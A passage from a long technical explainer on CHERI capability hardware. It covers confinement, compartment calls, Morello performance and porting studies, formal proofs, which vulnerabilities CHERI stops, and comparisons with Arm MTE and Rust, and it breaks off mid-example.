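Neither program has forged a capability or added rights to one. But the attack works only if permission to read a segment includes permission to load capabilities from it.

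CHERI has one permission for loading capabilities and another that lets loaded capabilities keep their permission to write. The system can stop the attack by withholding either one. Boebert's argument is correct for the "unmodified" machine he described, but it doesn't apply to machines with these extra permissions.

Miller and colleagues give a more general reply. In the systems they describe, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already has a capability for each of them. Anyone who wants to keep Bob from getting access to Carol through Alice can start Alice without a path to Bob. If a group of programs has no capability leading outside, nothing its members do can create one.

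Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* argues that critics reached overly pessimistic results because they often assumed every program was hostile, when a trusted program can enforce rules that the bare machine does not. For example, a small relay could pass numbers and text from the public program to the secret one, but no capabilities. The paper also explains why permissions alone do not show who can obtain a file's contents. Bob may have no permission to read a file, but if Alice can read it and talk to Bob, she can send him the contents. A program with secrets must therefore have no uncontrolled way to send out even ordinary data.

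Their argument explicitly excludes covert channels, so it does not fully solve Lampson's problem. Access control lists have the same limitation, since a program can signal by making a computer busy or idle under either system.

### KeyKOS, EROS, seL4 and Capsicum

By 1988, KeyKOS, the commercial operating system that Hardy's company sold, also provided a working example of confinement. It had "factories", programs that created new instances of other programs. A customer could use a factory to check whether a new instance would start with any capability that might let it send data out. If it would not, the customer could safely give the instance confidential data, because it could communicate only through the capabilities that the customer supplied.

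Miller and colleagues found both sides of the dispute in a single 1988 work by Karger. He wrote that capability systems had "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", but eight pages later he reported that KeyKOS had solved it, though KeyKOS occasionally needed two calls where another system needed one.

EROS, a research system that Jonathan Shapiro built on the ideas of KeyKOS, used a similar mechanism. In 2000 Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof that the mechanism enforced confinement in a mathematical model of the system. Later proofs about the seL4 kernel gave stronger evidence because they cover the code itself. In 2013 its developers proved that a suitably configured system prevents information from flowing between parts that should be separate, except through timing. The kernel also records which capabilities were derived from which others, so it can revoke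 a capability and everything derived from it, much as Redell had proposed.

These systems run on conventional processors and, like Hydra, enforce capabilities in the kernel. That works well for controlling access to files, devices and other programs, but it would be far too slow for checking individual pointers.

Ordinary Unix can provide some of the same protection. Miller and Shapiro compare two commands that copy a file:

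```sh
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The `cp` program receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. For `cat`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes on the descriptors, which are all `cat` needs. On ordinary Unix, `cat` could still open the user's other files.

Capsicum, which Robert Watson and others presented in 2010, lets FreeBSD programs give up access they don't need. Once a process enters "capability mode", it can no longer open files by name from the system's global directory. It can use only the descriptors it already has or receives from other processes, and each descriptor can carry limited rights. CHERI's designers drew on experience with Capsicum, which confines whole processes, but CHERI can also separate parts of a program within one process.

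### Calling another compartment

A compartment is a part of a program that can reach only the memory and functions given to it. Suppose a program on a CHERIoT microcontroller needs to decompress a picture from the internet, and its author doesn't trust the decompression library. The program and the library are in separate compartments, and a small trusted routine called the switcher handles calls between them:

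1. The program puts two capabilities in registers, one to read the compressed picture and one to write to an output buffer. It also supplies a sealed capability that identifies the library function it wants, and jumps to the switcher through a sentry.
2. The switcher records where to return on a "trusted stack" that neither compartment can reach.
3. It unseals the function's capability and finds the library's code and private data.
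4. It clears every register that does not hold an argument. It also limits the library to the unused part of the program's stack, the memory for temporary values, and fills that part with zeros.
5. The library runs. It can reach its own data, the picture and the output buffer, but not the rest of the program's memory.
6. When the library finishes, it jumps back to the switcher. The switcher clears whatever the library left on the stack or in registers, except for the result, and restores the program.

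Here the switcher always clears leftover capabilities, whereas on the Plessey 250 programmers had to do it themselves. The library could also try to keep the output buffer's capability and use it later. The program can prevent this by marking the capability as local. The library can store a local capability only on the stack, and the switcher erases it from there in step 6.

Switching between processes takes more work than switching between compartments. The processor has to enter the kernel and change page tables, and the new process may have to wait while the processor looks up addresses that are not in its cache. The kernel may also have to copy the picture from one process to the other or set up shared memory. Compartments share one address space, so the page tables stay the same and the program can just pass a pointer to the picture. Most of the extra work in a compartment call is saving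 and clearing registers and erasing the stack, so it grows with the amount of stack to erase.

Erasing stack memory suits microcontrollers because their stacks are small. CHERIoT explains that the CHERI team's 2015 design, meant for larger machines, instead gave each compartment its own stack. This avoids the erasing but uses more memory, and it made programs with several threads difficult to support. The 2015 design also entered the switcher through an exception and allowed only one switcher in each address space. With sentries, a system can have several switchers.

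### Dividing existing software

Even with a quick and safe switch between compartments, programmers must still decide where to put the boundaries. The decompression library is easy to confine because it needs only two buffers and returns one result. Many older programs share data structures among all their parts, and a compartment with pointers to most of those structures is hardly confined. CAP's programmers wrote a new operating system around protected procedures, but Cook's audit still found that many of these procedures had more privileges than they needed.

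Carl Shaw's team at Codasip had to start with the existing Linux kernel. By August 2025, the team had Linux 6.16 running with every kernel pointer as a capability, but had barely begun dividing the system into isolated parts. Edge reports that Shaw planned to begin with libraries outside the kernel, which CheriBSD could already isolate. Kernel modules, such as device drivers, would be harder to isolate because they need extensive access to the rest of the kernel.

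Elena Reshetova, an organizer of the conference where Shaw spoke, asked whether dividing the Linux kernel made sense, since its designers had never planned for it. Shaw agreed that it would be very challenging but thought it possible "at least to some extent", citing a research project that had tried something similar with other hardware. He also said that no current programming language helps programmers give each part of a program only the access it needs.

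## What Morello showed about speed, porting effort and proof

Before Morello, CHERI processors existed only in software emulators and on FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that ran them at only around 100 MHz. Morello, which Arm released in January 2022, ran at 2.5 GHz, fast enough for researchers to try CHERI on whole desktops and databases. *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform*, by Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, describes a 7-nanometre chip with four processor cores and a graphics processor, on a board with 16 GB of memory. Arm built it for research, not for sale, and by the time the paper was written, about 50 institutions had received some 450 boards.

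### Twelve months to adapt an existing processor

The designers had only 12 months, so they added capabilities to the Neoverse N1, a processor already in commercial use. They widened its registers to 129 bits, enough for a capability and its tag, and added tags to the caches. Morello can store the tags for main memory in a table, as earlier CHERI prototypes did, or in bits normally used for error correction, so researchers could compare the two methods.

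Morello reached its intended clock speed, although having to unpack compressed bounds at every access could have slowed the clock. The processor unpacks them while it calculates the address, and the capability check finishes slightly before the MMU's check. The chip's cores and caches took up less than 6 percent more area than those in the original design.

Morello's paths to memory kept their old width, so moving a capability could take several cycles. The branch predictor, which guesses where a program will go next, still predicted only addresses, not bounds. *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*, from the CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology, attributes these compromises to a very limited schedule and budget.

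### What slowed the prototype down

Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, set out to separate the overhead of these compromises from the overhead of CHERI itself. They put Morello's circuits on an FPGA so that they could change the design, and ran programs from the SPECint 2006 benchmarks. For each version of the design, they compared pure-capability code with ordinary Arm code on the same hardware. In 2024 Watson and colleagues repeated the tests with dynamic linking, in which a program loads its libraries separately when it starts. The average extra running times (geometric means) were:

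| Configuration | 2023, static linking | 2024, dynamic linking |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure-capability code on the original design** | 28.01% | 30.48% |
| **With a workaround for branch prediction** | 14.97% | 15.17% |
| **Also without a delay on capability stores** | 7.40% | 7.72% |
| **Also with a larger store queue** | 5.70% | 6.28% |
| **Estimate for an optimized design** | 1.8–3.0% | 2.2–3.2% |

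The first fix concerned jumps. A fast processor predicts where a jump leads and starts on the instructions there before confirming the destination. On CHERI the program counter is a capability, so a jump can change its bounds as well as its address. Morello cannot predict the new bounds, so any instruction that depends on them has to wait. This slows calls to short functions in other libraries the most.

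To avoid the wait, the team compiled the programs for what it called the Benchmark ABI, which keeps the same wide bounds on the program counter and uses plain addresses for jumps. Data pointers remain protected and all pointers keep their full size, but the program loses much of its protection against attacks that divert it to the wrong code. The 14.97 percent figure therefore does not describe fully protected code, which took 28 percent longer on the same design.

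The second fix changed the hardware. For revocation, the operating system needs to know which pages hold capabilities, so it can make the processor raise an exception when a program stores a capability on a page that does not permit them. The N1 had no efficient way to handle an exception that depends on the tag of the stored value, so Morello waits until the value is ready before translating the address. The team removed this delay on the FPGA. Newer Arm processors already handle a similar check for memory tagging, a different protection feature.

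The third fix enlarged the queue in which stores wait. An Arm processor can store two registers with one instruction. For ordinary registers this takes one cycle and one place in the queue, but for capabilities it takes two of each, because the paths to memory are too narrow. Arm had sized the queue for ordinary code, and capability code filled it up.

### Why wider pointers remain expensive

A better chip could avoid all three delays, but it would still have to store and move 128-bit pointers. Consider an item in a linked list:

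```c
struct node {
    struct node *next;
    struct node *previous;
    long value;
};
```

A linked-list node that holds two pointers and an eight-byte number takes 24 bytes on an ordinary 64-bit processor. On CHERI it takes 48, because the two pointers take 32 bytes and the compiler adds eight bytes of padding after the number so that the next node's pointers start at a multiple of 16. Morello's fastest data cache holds 64 KB, which is enough for about 2,730 of the smaller nodes but only half as many of the larger ones. A program that walks through a long list therefore waits for slower memory more often. An array of numbers takes the same space on both processors.

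To estimate this overhead alone, the Cambridge and Arm team compiled ordinary code that reserved 128 bits for each pointer but used only 64 of them. The last row of the table shows the results. The lower figure is for programs that can reach some global variables directly, and the higher one is for programs that must first find nearly every variable's address in a lookup table, as pure-capability code does now.

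The estimate assumes that the size of pointers is the main unavoidable overhead. The test programs checked no bounds, and they still used 64 bits for some saved registers and for the entries in the table of addresses. Among programs that actually used capabilities, the lowest average overhead was 5.70 percent. The 2 or 3 percent figure is a projection, though a plausible one, since the team had found specific remaining inefficiencies, such as the lack of a capability version of an instruction that compilers use to find items in arrays.

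The averages also cover only seven programs. The FPGA ran at about 10 MHz, and a set of runs took a week even with the suite's reduced "train" inputs. The excluded programs include old versions of the Perl interpreter and the GCC compiler that had not been adapted to CHERI, and a quantum simulator that ran 30 percent faster with wide pointers. In 2024 the team also turned revocation off, so the overheads of Cornucopia Reloaded would add to those measured. The team, which included some of Morello's designers, warned against treating measurements of the prototype as predictions for a commercial processor.

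### Independent measurements on the chip

Sun, Singer and Wang (2025), in *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, tested 20 workloads on a real Morello chip. Besides programs from the newer SPEC CPU2017 suite, they ran the SQLite database, the QuickJS JavaScript engine and LLaMA.cpp, which runs large language models. The chip's built-in counters recorded how often each program loaded a capability. These results are calculated from their running times:

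| Workload | Share of loads that fetch a capability | Extra time, full protection | Extra time, Benchmark ABI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **QuickJS** | 57% | 166% | not available |
| **xalancbmk (XML processing)** | 81% | 104% | 45% |
| **omnetpp (network simulation)** | 61% | 87% | 74% |
| **SQLite** | 50% | 61% | 55% |
| **leela (game playing)** | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| **nab (molecular modelling)** | 24% | 5% | 4% |
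| **LLaMA.cpp (text generation)** | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| **lbm (fluid simulation)** | 0.1% | 8% less | 8% less |

QuickJS took 59.87 seconds instead of 22.51, or 2.66 times as long. The paper's abstract gives the highest overhead as "1.65×", which counts only the extra time. The test ran more than 18,000 small JavaScript programs one after another, so the engine was constantly creating and discarding objects. A long-running script might behave differently.

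Programs that load many capabilities tend to slow down most, as one would expect if larger pointers cause the slowdown. Language models mostly read long arrays of numbers, which stay the same size. But the share of loads that are capabilities only roughly predicts overhead, since leela and nab have the same share and very different overheads.

The Benchmark ABI removed more than half of the slowdown for xalancbmk but little of it for SQLite or omnetpp. Better branch prediction alone would not be enough for programs like the last two. Sun and colleagues could not remove the delay on stores or enlarge the queue on a finished chip, so their results do not show how much of the remaining slowdown could not be removed by redesigning the chip.

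The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. The running times that Sun and colleagues list for 12 workloads give a geometric mean slowdown of about 32 percent with full protection, close to the 30.48 percent that the Cambridge and Arm team measured on different programs. In both studies, the slowdown varied widely between programs. Even if a future processor averages a 3 percent slowdown, a database or JavaScript engine may slow down much more.

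### Codasip's figures for its own processor

Codasip designed its X730 processor, originally called the A730, with CHERI as a commercial feature. A Codasip poster, *Commercializing CHERI on a Codasip A730 RISC-V application core* (Amaya García, 2024), describes the processor's performance as "comparable" to that of the same core without CHERI and reports an increase in area of about 4 percent. The poster gives no benchmark results to support the company's claims.

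*CHERI performance* (Shaw, 2026) gives more detail about where the X730 loses time. In a small benchmark that calculates checksums with a lookup table, ordinary code works out the table's address directly, but pure-capability code has to load a capability for the table from memory every time it calls the function. Codasip was working on a compiler change to reduce such loads.

Shaw's team also found slow code in the standard library. On an FPGA version of the X730, a new string-length routine was six times as fast as the old one on long strings. It uses RISC-V instructions that ordinary code can use too, so the improvement may not narrow the gap between CHERI and ordinary processors. Still, it shows that a benchmark can measure unfinished software as much as the hardware.

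### Six million lines of desktop software

To get CHERI's full memory protection, developers must recompile their programs and fix whatever breaks. Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021), in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, tried this on a large scale before the Morello boards were ready. In three months, with roughly one person working full time, they compiled about 6 million lines of C and C++ as pure-capability code, including the X11 display system, the KDE desktop and several applications.

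They changed 1,584 lines for CHERI, or 0.026 percent of the total. Sixty KDE libraries with 620,000 lines between them needed no changes to their C++ code. Most of the problems came from older C code that relied on details of ordinary processors:

- Some programs kept pointers in variables of type `long`, which has 64 bits and cannot hold a capability. The fix was usually to use `uintptr_t`, an integer type that C provides for holding pointers. The compiler found most of these cases.
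- Some data structures started at addresses divisible by eight but not by 16, so they could not hold valid capabilities.
- Several libraries calculated new pointers incorrectly after moving a block of memory.

The last problem was the hardest to find. It looks like this:

```c
char *text = malloc(100);
char *word = text + 40;
char *bigger = realloc(text, 200);
word = word + (bigger - text);
```

Here `realloc` enlarges the block and may move it. The last line is meant to correct `word` by adding the distance the block moved. The C standard doesn't allow this, but on an ordinary processor `word` usually ends up with the right address. On CHERI, `word` gets the new address but keeps the old bounds, so the program fails when it uses the pointer. The correct version, `word = bigger + 40`, derives the pointer from the new block.

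The failure may come long after the mistake and in a different part of the program. After spending a long time on two such bugs, the team added a compiler check that reports the bad calculation when it happens. Fontconfig, a library that finds fonts, needed 118 changes in 28,000 lines, 16 times the average rate, partly because it rebuilt pointers from stored data.

CHERI also exposed ordinary bugs. One X11 library read the byte before the start of a string, and KDE's window manager read outside the bounds of its data in two places. Fixes for such bugs counted towards the 1,584 lines, although the code was wrong on any processor.

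The number of changed lines is a poor measure of how long it takes to find them, and this team knew CHERI unusually well. Richardson had developed much of CHERI's support for C and C++ in his doctoral research. Watson and colleagues expected that developers without such experience would have needed significantly longer to find the `realloc` bugs. The count also excludes problems that the team left unfixed. They first tried a simpler desktop, where choosing one of the themes caused a bounds error and a crash, and they moved on to KDE without fixing it. They tested everything in emulators and could not test every function.

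The choice of software also helped. Much of the desktop was high-level C++, whose standard library handles many tasks that C programmers do with pointers, and the study left out web browsers and office suites. Earlier ports had needed changes to about 0.1 percent of lines. By 2023, the team that measured Morello's speed estimated that more than 70 organizations had together adapted over 100 million lines of code. The team reported that work on the Chromium browser and its JavaScript engine was still in progress.

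### Why language runtimes resist

Programs that run other programs, such as the engines for JavaScript and Ruby, are among the hardest to port. Many contain a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while the program runs and needs a new version for CHERI's instructions. Some save space by storing shortened pointers, which have no room for bounds and permissions.

Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa (2026) ported CRuby, the standard implementation of the Ruby language, to an emulated CHERI-RISC-V processor. They changed 464 lines, or 0.077 percent of the code, but left out the just-in-time compiler and the interface for calling functions in other languages. Their version passed 29,609 of 34,046 tests. The crash of one test program accounted for 2,931 of the failures, and a missing library accounted for another 818. The researchers had not found the cause of the remaining 688.

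CRuby's garbage collector shows why such code is difficult. It searches the stack for anything that looks like a pointer:

1. It takes the address of a local variable to find the top of the stack, then moves along the stack from there. On CHERI the bounds of that pointer cover only the one variable, so the second read fails. Liu and colleagues used the processor's stack pointer instead, since its bounds cover the whole stack.
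2. It treats a number as a pointer if the number matches the address of an object. On CHERI such a number has no tag, and following it causes an exception. The new version checks the tag first.
3. It records the objects in use in a bitmap made of `uintptr_t` values. The old code assumed that it could use every bit of each value. On CHERI the type occupies 128 bits, but only the 64 address bits can hold ordinary data. The new version uses a plain 64-bit type.

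The second change improves the collector. On an ordinary processor, a number that happens to look like a pointer can keep a dead object in memory. There were 350 such numbers in one set of tests, and tags let the collector rule them all out.

Other errors gave no warning, so a program can compile and run on CHERI and still produce wrong results. For example, CRuby counts the characters in a string by processing several bytes at once in a `uintptr_t`. On CHERI it ignored half of those bytes and returned the wrong count without causing an exception.

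A working port may also be less protected than one would expect of pure-capability code. Liu and colleagues did not give each Ruby object its own bounds, so a pointer to one object can reach everything else in the same block of CRuby's heap, and an overrun can still damage neighbouring objects. Narrower bounds would need further changes, because a runtime often uses a pointer to one object to find records elsewhere in the block.

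### What the proof covers

This protection depends on the rule that software cannot give itself more access. A single faulty instruction could break the rule, and ordinary testing cannot try every sequence of instructions. Teams at Cambridge and Edinburgh therefore proved mathematically that Morello's instruction set obeys the rule, and Thomas Bauereiss and others published the proof in 2022.

The proof needs an exact definition of "more access". *SCHERI* (2026), which deals with a different CHERI model, writes a capability as (p, b, e, t) and defines the comparison like this:

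(p, b, e, t) ⊑ (p′, b′, e′, t′) if p ⊑ p′, [b, e) ⊆ [b′, e′) and t = t′

In words, the first capability has no permissions that the second lacks, its address range lies within the second's, and the remaining field is the same in both. The eight-byte, read-only copy in the earlier example meets these conditions relative to the allocator's original capability.

The Morello theorem, called reachable capability monotonicity, confirms that during normal execution, code cannot add to the capabilities it can reach. CHERI's designers had intended this, and the theorem covers the full instruction set. An attacker could therefore choose every instruction and still gain no new access.

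According to Grisenthwaite and colleagues, the teams started from Arm's 62,000-line description of the instruction set. They translated it into a mathematical definition using Sail, a language for describing processors, and proved the theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof. The work uncovered three security flaws before Arm manufactured the chip. The teams also used the definition to generate tests.

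The theorem applies only until control passes to other code. *Morello-Cerise*, a 2025 proof, deals with encapsulation, which is the ability of trusted code to keep its private data safe while untrusted code runs alongside it.

Neither result shows that software hands out the right capabilities. If an allocator returns a capability with 60-byte bounds for a 40-byte object, the program can overrun the object without violating the theorem. The 2022 proof also uses a sequential model, so it does not cover several cores changing the same memory at once.

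The proof also does not cover the chip's circuits. It shows that the design on paper is sound, but an error in the circuits could still let a program forge a capability. The CHERI Alliance acknowledges that nobody could expect Arm to check Morello's hardware as thoroughly as a commercial chip. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) takes on circuit-level proof for a much smaller processor, working from its detailed circuit description.

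Timing is a separate problem. When a processor guesses wrongly about a jump, it discards the results, but the discarded instructions may have changed the cache. In a Spectre attack, an attacker measures how long later memory accesses take and can sometimes work out secret data from the timings. Morello does not let the processor use data from a load that fails its capability check, even temporarily, but its designers did not protect the branch predictor against Spectre. *SCHERI* pursues a separate proof for speculative execution on CHERI, aimed at cryptographic and other code whose timing must not depend on secrets.

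## Which attacks CHERI stops, which it does not, and what competes with it

The proofs show that software on Morello cannot give itself more access, but they don't show how many real attacks depend on doing so. Researchers have mostly estimated this by reading reports of old vulnerabilities and judging whether CHERI would have stopped each one. Only a few have attacked working CHERI systems.

If software sets bounds correctly, CHERI guarantees spatial safety, and revocation also protects reused memory. Neither helps when a program uses a valid pointer for the wrong purpose.

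### What the 70 percent figure counts

Supporters of memory safety often say that about 70 percent of serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (2026) gathers the main sources:

- Microsoft attributes about 70 percent of its CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) each year to memory safety.
- Google's Chromium browser project gives a similar share for its serious security bugs.
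- Mozilla found that 32 of 34 critical and high-severity bugs involved memory.
- US government guidance puts the share between 66 and 75 percent.

The company figures cover flaws in those companies' own software, much of it in C and C++. They are not counts of attacks, and they exclude stolen passwords and badly configured servers. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) cites a Google estimate of about 75 percent across the industry for flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed.

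Memory-safety errors can make up a much smaller share of the vulnerabilities in other software. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues used a language model to classify ten years of reports about seven database systems. The model identified memory-safety errors in 92 of 1,448 CVEs, or 6.4 percent. They treat this as a rough estimate because nobody checked the model's answers against a known set and a report counted only if three runs agreed.

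### How many past flaws CHERI would have stopped

In *Security analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) found that CHERI in its default configuration would have stopped only 31 percent of the vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. According to Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs*, the share rises to about 43 percent if CHERI is combined with existing protections. The most important of these is clearing memory before a program uses it, because CHERI does not stop the program from reading data left there earlier. Adding revocation would raise the share to at least two thirds. CHERI therefore needs both additions to stop most of the memory-safety bugs in Microsoft's 70 percent.

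Watson and colleagues, who ported the KDE desktop, did a similar review of five years of its security problems. They judged that CHERI would have substantially mitigated 73.8 percent of the advisories and patches, but they too assumed that revocation was available.

Operating system kernels are a harder case. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, classified 439 vulnerabilities in Linux and FreeBSD, with at least two people examining each:

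| What goes wrong | Vulnerabilities | Does CHERI stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Access outside an object** | 94 | yes |
| **Use of an invalid pointer** | 60 | yes |
| **Use after free** | 113 | only with revocation |
| **Use of uninitialized memory** | 31 | no |
| **Freeing the same memory twice** | 14 | no |
| **Other errors, such as missing permission checks and endless loops** | 127 | no |

The first five rows cover 71 percent of the vulnerabilities, close to the familiar figure. CHERI would stop 61 percent with revocation and 35 percent without it. The lower figure applies to the CheriBSD kernel that Li and colleagues studied, which did not revoke its own pointers. They were not sure that revocation in the kernel could be made practical, since a kernel may allocate memory for every network packet.

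Even 35 percent may overstate the benefit, because the most common invalid pointer is a null pointer, which contains the address zero and usually crashes an ordinary kernel too. Without the invalid pointers, CHERI's share before revocation is 21 percent. But the vulnerabilities it stops include those most likely to give an attacker control of the machine.

These results do not support the claim by UKRI (2025), the British research funding body, that recompiling code for CHERI would allow 100 percent of historically reported memory-safety vulnerabilities to be mitigated. Recompiling does not provide revocation or clear old data. A suitable memory allocator can catch a double free, as CheriBSD's does for ordinary programs, but the allocator is separate software.

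Use after free also remains a concern even with revocation. A security researcher who writes as roundofthree examined bugs planted in the web server nginx. Revocation would have stopped the researcher's own attack, which needed the freed memory to be reused, but some bugs might be exploitable before reuse. *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilities* (Shaw, 2026) examined flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and concluded that temporal safety had to improve.

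### When every pointer is valid

One vulnerability in Linux let any user end other people's connections to network storage because the driver failed to check that the user was an administrator. Every pointer the driver used was valid and within its bounds, so CHERI had nothing to detect. The hardware enforces limits on a program's memory access, but it cannot determine which users the program should use that access for.

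CHERI can also miss type confusion. If a C program treats a pointer to a customer record as a pointer to an invoice, the processor can still allow the access, because the capability is valid and the access falls within its bounds. The tag distinguishes a pointer from ordinary data but does not record the type of object it points to.

When CHERI detects an error, the safest response is often to stop the affected component, so an attacker who could have taken over a server without CHERI may still be able to crash it repeatedly. Safe programming languages avoid some of these crashes because their compilers reject the faulty code before it runs.

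Spectre attacks are a problem for a similar reason. Morello blocks out-of-bounds loads even when the processor is running instructions on a guess, but it does not block loads that a capability permits. Suppose a login routine has a capability for a stored password. An attacker may be able to make the processor guess wrongly and briefly run instructions that load the password and use it to choose which table entry to read. CHERI allows the routine to load the password, and the position of the table entry left in the cache reveals part of it.

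CHERI's designers have worked on such leaks for years, and a presentation by the University of Cambridge (2019) lists the features that year's design includes to resist them. Even a successful leak reveals only data, not a usable capability.

### A malicious library

Compartments are supposed to contain an attacker who already controls part of a program. Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, tested this on Morello boards. They assumed an attacker had put malicious code into a library, perhaps by tampering with a package that developers download. The library ran in its own compartment but could call common system functions.

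The team wrote a program that started from one capability, searched the memory it covered for others, and then searched the memory that those covered. On a well-isolated system the search would never leave the library's own compartment. The team tried four ways to find a capability that led outside:

| Where the library looked | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with its defences on |
|---|---|---|
| **Values that earlier functions had left on the stack** | worked | blocked by separate stacks |
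| **A record that the system returns when a program loads a library** | worked | worked |
| **Freed memory that nobody had cleared** | worked | worked |
| **The library's own pointers to memory it had freed** | worked | blocked by revocation |

On CheriBSD, the malicious library followed the library loader's record to capabilities for the main program's memory and used them to read a private encryption key. The team had used a debugger to find the key's approximate location, so a real attacker might have had to search longer.

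All of these attacks stayed within the hardware's rules, using powerful capabilities in a record that the loader had given the library. Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems, compilers and loaders, and propose sealing the record. Morello Linux did worse partly because it had no built-in defences for dividing a program into compartments.

The results still matter for CHERI's claim to be a lower-overhead alternative to separate processes. Compartments share an address space, so one misplaced capability can give access to most of a program's memory, whereas a process gains no access by learning an address in another process. The proofs assume that trusted software hands out the right capabilities, which it did not do here.

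### Flipping a single bit

CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from its threat model. An attacker with physical access to a device can sometimes change bits in memory with a laser, or make the processor skip part of an instruction by disturbing its power supply. In a master's thesis at KTH in Sweden, Schreyer examined how much of CHERI's protection would survive such attacks.

Schreyer simulated such faults in an emulated CHERI-RISC-V processor. Some faults changed a tag, a capability's bounds or the bitmap that records freed memory, and others made the processor skip a capability check. One or two faults were enough for a buffer overflow, a use-after-free, an attack that changed a security setting and another that diverted the program to other code.

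The counts are minimums because the emulator could change exactly the right bit at the right moment, which is much harder on a real chip. None of these attacks worked without a fault. A more elaborate attack failed even with faults, partly because CHERI's larger pointers did not fit in the space the attacker could overwrite.

Schreyer recommends using error-correcting memory for the tags, repeating checks, and using a cryptographic code to detect changes to a capability, much as the Plessey 250 used checksums.

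### Memory tagging

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) is CHERI's closest competitor in hardware. It is a form of the memory colouring that designers hope to combine with CHERI, so its "tags" are colours and not validity bits. Each 16-byte piece of memory has one of 16 colours, and four unused bits of the pointer hold the matching one:

1. A program asks for memory. The allocator picks a colour, say 5, and applies it to both the block and the pointer.
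2. At each access, the processor compares the two colours. If they differ, it reports an error, either immediately or the next time the program enters the kernel.
3. When the program frees the block, the allocator changes the block's colour. The old pointer still has colour 5, so it stops working.
4. The allocator later reuses the block and picks a new colour. If this happens to be 5 again, the old pointer works and the error goes unnoticed.

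With MTE, pointers keep their normal size, so most programs need no changes outside the allocator. But the protection depends partly on chance. An allocator can give neighbouring blocks different colours, which reliably catches an overrun into the next block, but a pointer that jumps further may land on a block with a matching colour. MTE also cannot detect an overrun between fields of the same object.

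Microsoft points out that an attacker who learns a memory block's colour, for example through a Spectre attack, can build a pointer that MTE accepts. CHERI's protection does not depend on keeping such a value secret.

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, strengthens this approach. It checks colours at every access, uses allocators that separate objects by type, and adds measures to stop colours leaking through speculative execution. It still relies on a small set of colours, so it makes attacks harder but cannot rule them out the way CHERI's bounds can.

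### MTE and CHERI on the same databases

Meignan--Masson and colleagues compared CHERI and MTE by reproducing common bugs and running each test 200 times. CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access. MTE caught 89 percent of them and 88 percent of uses after free, but did not protect the stack or global variables on the Linux server they used. Neither detected reads of uninitialized memory.

The team then adapted six database systems. They ran MTE on a commercial Ampere server and CHERI on a Morello board, and compared each with unprotected code on the same machine:

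| Database | Slowdown with MTE | Slowdown with CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| **Redis** | 1% | 5% |
| **LevelDB, data in memory** | 7% | 53% |
| **SQLite** | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| **LadyBugDB** | 9–14% | negligible |
| **MySQL** | at most 6% | could not be ported |
| **DuckDB** | within 5% on average | only simple queries worked |

Meignan--Masson and colleagues summarize the overhead as 5 to 10 percent for MTE and 20 to 60 percent for CHERI, but LevelDB is the only complete database they measured on CHERI that falls in the CHERI range. LevelDB keeps recent data in a structure full of pointers, and CHERI doubles the size of each pointer. LadyBugDB stores its connections mostly as integers. It ran slower with MTE because the allocator had to tag each block of memory.

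The results depend as much on the workload as on the database. Sun and colleagues had found SQLite 61 percent slower on Morello with a different workload. The measurements also leave out the overhead of revocation, which Morello Linux does not support, and this favours CHERI. The choice of hardware favours MTE, because the Ampere server is a finished product and Morello is a hurried prototype.

CHERI increased memory use by up to 66 percent and usually required more porting work than MTE. Redis needed 140 added lines of code for CHERI and 61 for MTE, while LevelDB needed about a dozen for each. The team could not port MySQL to CHERI because it depends on the encryption library OpenSSL, and they found no pure-capability version of that library. MTE avoids this problem because it lets protected and unprotected libraries run together.

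### Rewriting the software in Rust

The programming language Rust prevents most memory errors without special hardware. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each object and rejects code that might use the object after it has been freed. It also inserts bounds checks where it cannot prove in advance that an access is safe. Programmers can bypass some of these rules in sections marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

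Li and colleagues compared Rust and CHERI on 234 vulnerabilities in Linux device drivers. They judged that Rust would have prevented 84 percent, CHERI with revocation 70 percent, and CHERI without revocation 38 percent. Rust did better mainly because it also prevents many errors in initializing memory, releasing resources and coordinating threads. Neither would have prevented any of the seven vulnerabilities caused by missing permission checks.

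CHERI and Rust can work together. CHERI would have stopped a few errors that Rust would not, including six accesses to the wrong memory caused by faulty driver designs. It also limits the damage from unsafe Rust code, where one bad pointer can otherwise reach all of a program's memory.

The main obstacle to Rust is the existing code. Converting the core of the FreeBSD kernel to pure-capability code took about seven months, and many drivers then needed only a few changed lines. A Rust version would mean rewriting those drivers. Developers can avoid much of this work by using safe languages only for new code. On Android, where Google has done this, memory-safety bugs fell from 76 percent of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024.

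DARPA, which funded CHERI's early development, is also trying to automate the rewriting. In 2024 it announced TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust. Translation is difficult because C leaves out information that Rust needs. Consider a function that clears a buffer, first in C and then in Rust:

```c
void clear(char *buffer, int n);
```

```rust
fn clear(buffer: &mut [u8])
```

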